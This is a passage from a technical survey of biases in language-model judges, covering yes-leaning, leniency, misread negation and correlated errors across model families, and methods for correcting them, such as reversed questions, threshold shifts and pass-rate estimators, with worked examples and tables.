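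A floor that covers most of the false agreement also does not prove a lean. Two independent copies of the judge with no fault would have a false agreement of 4% and a floor of 2.6%, so the floor would cover 64% of it. A lean mainly changes the size of the floor. In the study, matching the thresholds removed the surplus of "yes", and the errors this eliminated were mostly ones that a contradiction check can find. On three of the four datasets with opposed claims, the floor covered 71% to 85% of false agreement before matching and 30% to 45% afterwards. The share of false agreement in which both models reversed the pair consistently rose from at most 5% to between 17% and 29%.

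Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for about half of false agreement, and the models' individual error rates account for the rest. On a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 12.8%, about twice the best pair's 6.3%, because its models were less accurate.

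The family comparison used the probes rather than the models' stated answers. Gorbett and colleagues had fitted the probes' thresholds on labelled data, which should remove most of any lean. The result therefore shows that different model families share mistakes, but not whether they share a lean towards "yes".

### Shared mistakes that look like leniency

A judge can approve many wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging, even if it has no tendency to approve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

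Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated that of stronger ones. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions they both get wrong, so the judge credits the weaker model with 72 correct answers instead of 60. The judge's TPR is 100% and its TNR is 70%. It looks lenient only because it compared each answer with its own.

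Kohli measured how much such overlap reduces the number of independent votes in a panel. Nine judges from seven families labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes on the main dataset and 2.35 and 2.48 on two others. Pooling items with different true labels can exaggerate the correlation between judges, but that doesn't explain this result, because the panel was equivalent to only 1.85 to 2.40 votes within each true label.

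Here too, using judges from different model families helped little. Error correlations averaged about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation over all pairs from 0.39 to 0.46. Mixed panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also performed worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. Errors were even more correlated across repeated votes from one model, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, and five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

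Kohli's judges may also have shared a lean towards the label "contradiction". All nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The wrong answer was "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 (51%), although only 16.5% of all items were true contradictions.

That comparison makes the lean look larger than it is. Each item has only two wrong labels, so if the errors had split evenly between them, about 19 to 22 of the 51 would still have been "contradiction". The errors did split almost evenly where the true label was entailment (the sentence does follow), with 12 for "contradiction" and 11 for "neutral". The excess comes from the neutral items, 14 of which were labelled "contradiction" and at most seven given any other wrong label. People also disagreed about many of these items. A shared lean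 is plausible, but the numbers are small, and it would be a lean towards finding conflict between two sentences, which is different from agreeableness.

The judges shared a clearer lean when they chose the better of two responses. All nine favoured the response labelled A, even though Kohli randomised the positions and the prompt warned against position bias. Kohli also reversed the order of the labels in the main task, which left the effective number of votes almost unchanged at 2.15. That reversal changes the order of the options but not the polarity of the question, so it does not test for acquiescence.

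Different models can also all be too strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On six of seven sets of graded criteria, all four gave lower average ratings than people did. On essays by language learners, people put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A second model of Jev's type was less consistently strict, rating below people on only four of the sets.

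The three language-model judges also repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. The researchers expected 50%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. That baseline already includes the shared severity, so the overlap beyond it must be specific to particular items. A panel can therefore have both a common lean and correlated errors that correcting the lean would not remove.

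### Reversed questions divide the models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* is the largest comparison of models on reversed questions. It tested 29 models on whether conclusions about what is probable, possible or certain follow from short premises. Each question came in two polarities, such as "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?" The bias score is a model's accuracy when "yes" is right minus its accuracy when "no" is right. For a model that always answers, this equals twice its share of "yes" answers, minus one, so a score of −0.25 means it answered "yes" about 38% of the time. Errors from misreading negation largely cancel out in the score, because valid and invalid conclusions have equal weight.

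Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", and the average score was only +0.04. All four Gemma 4 models and all three OpenAI models leaned towards "no", while all three DeepSeek-R1 models leaned towards "yes". The six Qwen3 models split evenly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 leaned in opposite directions.

The published accuracies also show how often each model accepted valid conclusions (its TPR) and rejected invalid ones (its TNR). Averaging each rate over the two polarities cancels any yes-lean. The table gives these averages for the nine models that scored above 50% both when "yes" was right and when "no" was right.

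| Model | Bias (positive = "yes") | Valid conclusions accepted | Invalid conclusions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | 87% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | 82% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.13 | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.17 | 76% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.03 | 69% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.23 | 78% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | 83% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.32 | 77% | 61% |
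| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | 72% | 34% |

All nine models accepted valid conclusions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones, as did 25 of the full set of 29. Most of the nine also leaned towards the word "no". In these data, the models share a tendency to accept the conclusion but have no common preference for "yes" or "no".

A shared tendency to accept statements could also explain the surplus of "yes" that Gorbett and colleagues found, since accepting a claim in their study always meant saying "yes". This is only a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just three kinds of invalid inference, one of them a well-known fallacy, and the invalid items may just have been harder for the models. The models also had reasoning turned off where possible, and they were solving logic problems rather than grading answers.

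The Llama and OpenAI models that Hwang and colleagues tested also leaned in opposite directions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found at least one measurable response bias in each of its 23 configurations, but no common direction. Where Claude models had a sizable position preference on yes/no questions, they favoured the option printed last, while both Gemini models favoured the one printed first.

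Opposite leans are useful in a panel. A no-leaning judge asked "Is this answer correct?" has the same error rates as an equally yes-leaning judge asked the reversed question. Five yes-leaning and four no-leaning versions of the example judge would therefore pass 93% of correct answers and catch 87% of incorrect ones, the same as the panel split between two questions. But a developer can't assume that judges lean in opposite directions without measuring each one on the task.

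### A test that would decide it

Correlated error is well established across several tasks and most of the large model families. There is good evidence that models are lenient together on particular tasks, although the essay ratings show that they can also be severe together. A shared tilt toward acquiescence has been shown only in the narrow sense that the open-weight models in Gorbett and colleagues' study accepted too many claims under one prompt. No study has shown it for a panel of judges grading answers, and the results on reversed questions are evidence against a tilt that all models share.

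Jain and colleagues' published data would make a good test. A researcher could ask each judge "Is this comment valid?" and "Is this comment invalid?" in separate conversations, using the 453 invalid comments and an equal number of valid ones. With 14 judges, this would take 25,368 calls. The near-typical rates of 96% and 24% would swap on the reversed question if they came entirely from a yes-lean, and stay the same if they came from leniency. Asking each question twice would show how many verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. Printing "yes or no" in half the prompts and "no or yes" in the other half would keep a shared preference for the first or second option from being mistaken for a shared yes-lean.

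The same data could show whether a yes-lean explains why judges agree on wrong verdicts. The researcher would compare how often two judges both accept an invalid comment when asked the same question and when asked opposite questions. For two independent copies of the yes-leaning judge, the rate would fall from 27% to 6%. For two copies of the lenient judge, it would stay at 27%, and judges that share a misconception would also keep agreeing.

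Testing whether models in general lean the same way would require counting families rather than individual models, because related models are likely to share training data and methods. The 14 judges come from only five companies. If each company's direction were a coin toss, all five would lean the same way one time in 16. With seven unrelated families, all seven would lean the same way by chance one time in 64, but at least six would do so one time in eight.

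## Correcting a lean, and testing whether the correction worked

Some corrections change a judge's individual verdicts, while others adjust only the developer's reported pass rate. Most work against a yes-lean, and fewer work against leniency. None can detect errors that every judge on a panel misses.

### Asking both questions

A developer can ask the judge both questions in a reversed pair, keep the verdict when the two answers agree in meaning, and send contradictions to a person or a stronger check. This method needs no labelled items or access to the judge's probabilities, but it doubles the number of calls and adds the work of reviewing contradictions.

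The table shows the procedure applied to the judges in the running example, assuming that half the answers are correct and that a judge's mistakes on the two questions are independent.

| Fault | Accuracy on "Is it correct?" alone | Pairs sent for review | Accuracy of the verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| Yes-lean | 68% | 52% | 87% |
| Leniency | 68% | 36% | 78% |
| Misread negation | 80% | 39% | 89% |

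If a judge automatically says "yes" both when asked whether an answer is correct and when asked whether it contains an error, it contradicts itself, so a reviewer sees the answer. With the yes-leaning judge, only 6% of all answers end up with a wrong verdict that nobody reviews. With the lenient judge, the figure is 14%, because "yes, it is correct" and "no, it contains no error" are consistent and don't trigger a review. When the lenient judge gives consistent verdicts on an incorrect answer, it approves the answer 54% of the time, slightly more than the 52% when it is asked only once.

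These figures are calculations, and no published experiment seems to have had people resolve a judge's contradictions. If a real judge repeated its mistakes under both questions, fewer pairs would go to review and more wrong verdicts would remain. The workload also depends heavily on the judge, since inconsistency rates varied widely in Hwang and colleagues' study.

The reviewer should also get a random sample of the consistent pairs. Without it, the procedure can't detect leniency or a misconception that persists across both questions. The sample also provides labelled items, which several of the other corrections need.

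The stronger check could be another call to a model. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) show a model the opposite framing of its question, have it write guidelines for a fair answer, and then ask it to revise its original answer. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference in bias between framings by 92% on average across eight small open-weight models. The right answer on that test was always "Unknown", which rewards caution. The gain may not carry over to a judge that must choose between "correct" and "incorrect", because it has no such safe option.

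### Shifting the yes/no probabilities

Bhatt and Ivanova correct the probabilities from which a model chooses its response. Their method has five steps:

1. For each question, add up the probabilities of the different forms of "yes", and do the same for "no". The uncorrected response is the word with the larger total.
2. Divide the questions into five parts and set one part aside.
3. On the other four parts, average the logarithm of the "yes" probability and the logarithm of the "no" probability. Let δ be half the difference between the two averages.
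4. On the part set aside, subtract δ from the logarithm for "yes", add it to the logarithm for "no", and choose the larger.
5. Repeat until every part has had its turn.

The paper describes step 4 with the signs the other way round. That would double a yes-lean, so it is probably a misprint.

Suppose the averages are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.4 for "no", which makes δ 0.5. An item with −0.6 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no" originally gets a "yes". The correction changes these values to −1.1 and −0.4, so the response becomes "no". In effect, the method moves the threshold from zero to the model's average margin, which removes the constant offset described earlier without changing the ranking of the items.

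In all four combinations of question set and prompt type, the average lean fell to within about 10% of its original size. Average accuracy rose by between 1.4% and 7.2% of its previous value.

The method doesn't require labels showing which items deserve a "yes", but it assumes that half of them do. Consider a judge with no lean, whose margins average +4 for correct answers and −4 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 2. If 92.5% of the answers are correct, the average margin is 3.4. The method would treat this as a lean and raise the threshold to 3.4, and the judge would then reject 38% of correct answers instead of 2%.

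Fitting the offset δ on both questions in each reversed pair removes only the yes-lean, because a consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one of them. Fitting it on balanced items under a single question also removes leniency, because it centres the verdicts whatever the cause, but for a lenient judge that offset has the wrong sign on the reversed question.

Shifting the threshold can't fix a ranking that is wrong because the judge misread negation, or recover evidence the judge ignored when it defaulted to "yes". It also requires access to the judge's probabilities. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* suggests, based on research on older models, that calibration can often remove strong leans. This may be harder for judges that reason first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model outputs "yes" or "no".

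### Replacing "yes" and "no"

Removing "yes" and "no" from the response should remove a preference for either word, but other preferences can take its place. Huang, Lu and Cai (*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, 2026) asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. On plain yes/no questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", and the average share of "yes" was about 39% instead of 50%, a lean of 0.11.

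When the models answered with letters that stood for full statements about the story, they slightly favoured the statement listed second (0.05) and the one that repeated the question's term (0.08). A judge asked "Is this answer correct?" might therefore choose "The answer is correct" too often. Swapping the order of the options would not prevent this, so the developer would have to vary the question's wording too. A model can also lean towards affirming when it answers with letters, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found for GPT-5.6-Luna.

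A graded scale gives the judge more verdicts to switch between when a question is reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the wording of the question changed but its polarity did not. Beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for 1-to-5 ratings of coherence, compared with 5.7 points for yes/no questions about facts. When Bellibatlu merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from the number of options. The developer must still choose a passing score, and a lenient judge will rate too many answers above it.

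Letting the judge answer in prose, as in the free-text experiment described earlier, removes the fixed response, but a second model then has to interpret each answer. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this step by having models begin with "yes" or "no" and complete the sentence. A fixed rule interpreted the opening word, and a second model interpreted the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

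For the negative questions, the models' story-by-story judgments read from whole sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with those from unrestricted prose. Their correlation with the judgments read from the opening words was only 0.67. Reading the whole sentence therefore recovers many verdicts that the opening word alone would reverse. Letters that stood for full statements also remained reliable when the question was negative. But the second model makes its own mistakes. For plain questions, closer checks supported its reading in only about half of the conflicts.

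None of these formats addresses leniency. A judge with a generous standard can apply it in letters, numbers or prose.

### Moving a panel's threshold

A stricter voting rule, such as the earlier seven approvals out of nine or Jain and colleagues' four-vote rule, can offset a yes-lean or leniency without changing the question. It needs no extra calls, but the developer needs labelled items to choose how many approvals to require.

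A small labelled set can make that choice unreliable. If a judge rejects 48% of 50 incorrect answers, its true TNR could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. Across that range, nine independent copies under the rule of seven would catch between 64% and 98% of errors, compared with 89% if the TNR is exactly 48%.

It is better to run the whole panel on the labelled items and count what it would pass and catch at each threshold. These counts reflect any correlation between the judges' errors, which a calculation from a single judge's rates leaves out. The developer should check the chosen threshold on new labelled items, because picking the best of several makes that threshold look better than it is.

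Errors that every judge approved were common in Jain and colleagues' data. Any threshold that catches such errors also rejects every correct answer that the panel approves unanimously.

### Correcting the reported pass rate

If only the overall pass rate matters, a developer can leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. The estimator that Lee and colleagues recommend comes from solving the earlier formula for the share of approved answers. Let q₁ be the TPR, q₀ the TNR and p the observed pass rate. The estimated share of correct answers is

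(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, meaning that the judge is better than chance. For a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 that passes 94% of answers, it gives

(0.94 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.19 / 0.21 = 0.905

If the judge passes 95% instead, the estimate is 0.20 / 0.21 = 0.952. One extra point in the pass rate adds almost five points to the estimate because the formula divides by 0.21. A one-point error in the TPR matters about as much. With a TPR of 0.95 and the original 94% pass rate, the estimate would be 0.95. A one-point error in the TNR changes the estimate by less than half a point.

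Most of the labels should therefore go to correct answers. With 200 labels, the best split is about 160 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. Even with that split and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about four points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the corrected judge's two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% for it to do better than the labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they assessed this way was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between two chatbots' responses, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. In the Chatbot Arena test, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they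 were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction is more useful when a developer can use one set of labels to evaluate many models. It stays valid if the share of correct answers changes, but some alternatives do not. One of them, used in prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled items to the judge's pass rate. If half of those items are correct, the judge above would pass 85.5% of them, so the method would subtract 35.5 points from every pass rate and turn 94% into 58.5%.

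Both methods can go wrong if the judge's rates change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system really improves by two points, from 63% to 65%. The judge has a TPR of 90% on the old version's answers but 87% on the new version's, perhaps because their style differs. With a TNR of 95% on both, the measured score falls by a quarter of a point, and dividing the change by a common factor can't restore the right sign.

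Different material can change the rates much more than that. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people checked the marks. The published counts give a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 97%, so this judge was strict, unlike Jain and colleagues' lenient judges. It passed 62.1% of the answers, while people passed 72.0%. Someone who corrected the 62.1% with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would get −61%. The mistake is obvious here because the value is impossible, but a smaller mismatch would give a wrong number that looks plausible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two kinds of correction but leaves item-dependent error rates and panels of several judges to future research.

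The same algebra can adjust a requirement instead of a score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's rates on a small labelled set and then adjusts the pass mark. Suppose a model has to answer 90% of questions correctly, and the judge approves 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. The judge should then approve at least 93.9% of the model's answers.

None of these methods improves any individual verdict. In the worked example, the judge approved 940 of 1,000 answers, and about 71 of those are wrong. The estimator gives that number but can't identify which answers they are. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that does make predictions for individual prompts. It learns patterns from many automatic ratings and then aligns them with a small set of human ones. But if none of the automatic raters responds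 to a certain kind of error, the patterns probably won't reflect it either.

### JudgeSense and the design of a polarity test

The first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026, shows how a test can record contradictions where there are none. It gave nine judges pairs of prompts with the same meaning and counted how often the two responses matched. Four of its five prompts about facts asked whether a text was correct. The other asked whether the text contained factual errors, so "NO" meant it was accurate. The scoring compared the words of the responses, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly was counted as contradicting itself.

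All nine judges scored about 0.60 on this task, or 0.63 after Bellibatlu removed the six pairs, out of 125, that a checking model had marked as not equivalent. Four of the ten possible pairings of the five prompts include the inverted prompt. If the pairings were equally common, 50 of the 125 pairs were affected, and a perfectly consistent judge would have scored 75/125, or 0.60. Removing six affected pairs would have raised this to 75/119, or 0.63. The judges' scores were therefore almost exactly what a perfectly consistent judge would have received. The checking model reasonably accepted most of the affected pairs, because the two questions in each pair do ask for the same assessment.

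The first version also listed the correct choice first in every comparison of two texts, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and stable. Bellibatlu withdrew the data and rebuilt the benchmark with 880 items and 25 judges. Each comparison now appears in both orders, and all the prompts for a task have the same polarity.

The rebuilt version also repeats prompts unchanged and subtracts the judge's disagreement rate on those repeats from its rate on reworded prompts. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same response to 95.6% of reworded pairs and 100% of repeated ones, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

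Subtracting repeat disagreement can understate a noisy judge's lean. If a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability a under one wording and b under the other, the expected loss of agreement is (a − b)². Agreement on an item therefore falls by 100 points if the judge switches completely from "no" to "yes", but by only four if its share of "yes" rises from 40% to 60%. Bellibatlu therefore doesn't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%. To measure a lean in a noisy judge, a researcher should compare the shares of "yes" instead of counting changed responses.

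With the inverted prompt gone, the rebuilt benchmark no longer tests polarity. The released code can convert responses to a common verdict, so another researcher could add reversed questions. A sound test would have these features:

- Every item appears under both questions, in separate conversations, and the questions are true opposites.
- Half the prompts print "yes or no" and half print "no or yes".
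- Half the items are correct and half are incorrect, with reliable labels. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks for misreading by asking whether a model repeats its original answer when the question is negated. With yes/no questions a repeated word could also come from a lean, and the labels make it possible to tell which.
- Each judge gets some identical prompts twice, and some rewordings that keep the polarity. Under each of the rewordings that Dong and colleagues tried, at least 15 of the 16 models stayed reluctant to endorse the tool.
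- A written rule converts every response to a verdict before any comparison. The test avoids questions like "Isn't this answer correct?", where the rule itself would be unreliable.

Before paying for real judges, a researcher can run scripted judges through the same code. A judge that is always right should produce no contradictions, and one that always says "yes" should produce only yes/yes pairs. The always-right judge would have exposed the fault in the first JudgeSense. Detecting a small lean also takes many items. If a judge contradicts itself on 6% of pairs, the margin of error on the difference between yes/yes and no/no is about 1.5 points with 1,000 pairs and nearly 5 points with 100 pairs.

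To check whether a correction worked, the researcher repeats the test on items that weren't used to fit it. Removing a yes-lean should bring the difference between yes/yes and no/no pairs close to zero and make the TPR and TNR similar under both questions. Moving the threshold should change c and leave d' about the same. A judge that approves every item never contradicts itself, so a drop in contradictions is weak evidence on its own.

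Tests should also run the judge in the software that will use it. When Bellibatlu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, the model's agreement with itself across repeated runs fell from 100% to 91% on factual questions.

### Which correction removes which fault

In this table, "average only" means that the correction repairs the pass rate but no individual verdict.

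| Correction | Yes-lean | Leniency | Misread negation | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask both questions and review contradictions | Flags most mistakes | No | Flags most mistakes | No |
| Shift the yes/no probabilities | Yes, unless it is a reflex | Only if fitted to one question on balanced items | No | No |
| Use full statements as options, or prose | Mostly, but other preferences may appear | No | Often | No |
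| Use a graded scale | Mostly, at the cost of less stable verdicts | No | Not tested | No |
| Split a panel between the two questions | Yes | No | No, slightly worse | No |
| Set the panel's threshold from labelled items | Yes, for one question | Yes, for one question | No | No |
| Correct the pass rate | Average only | Average only | Average only | Average only, using the panel's own rates |
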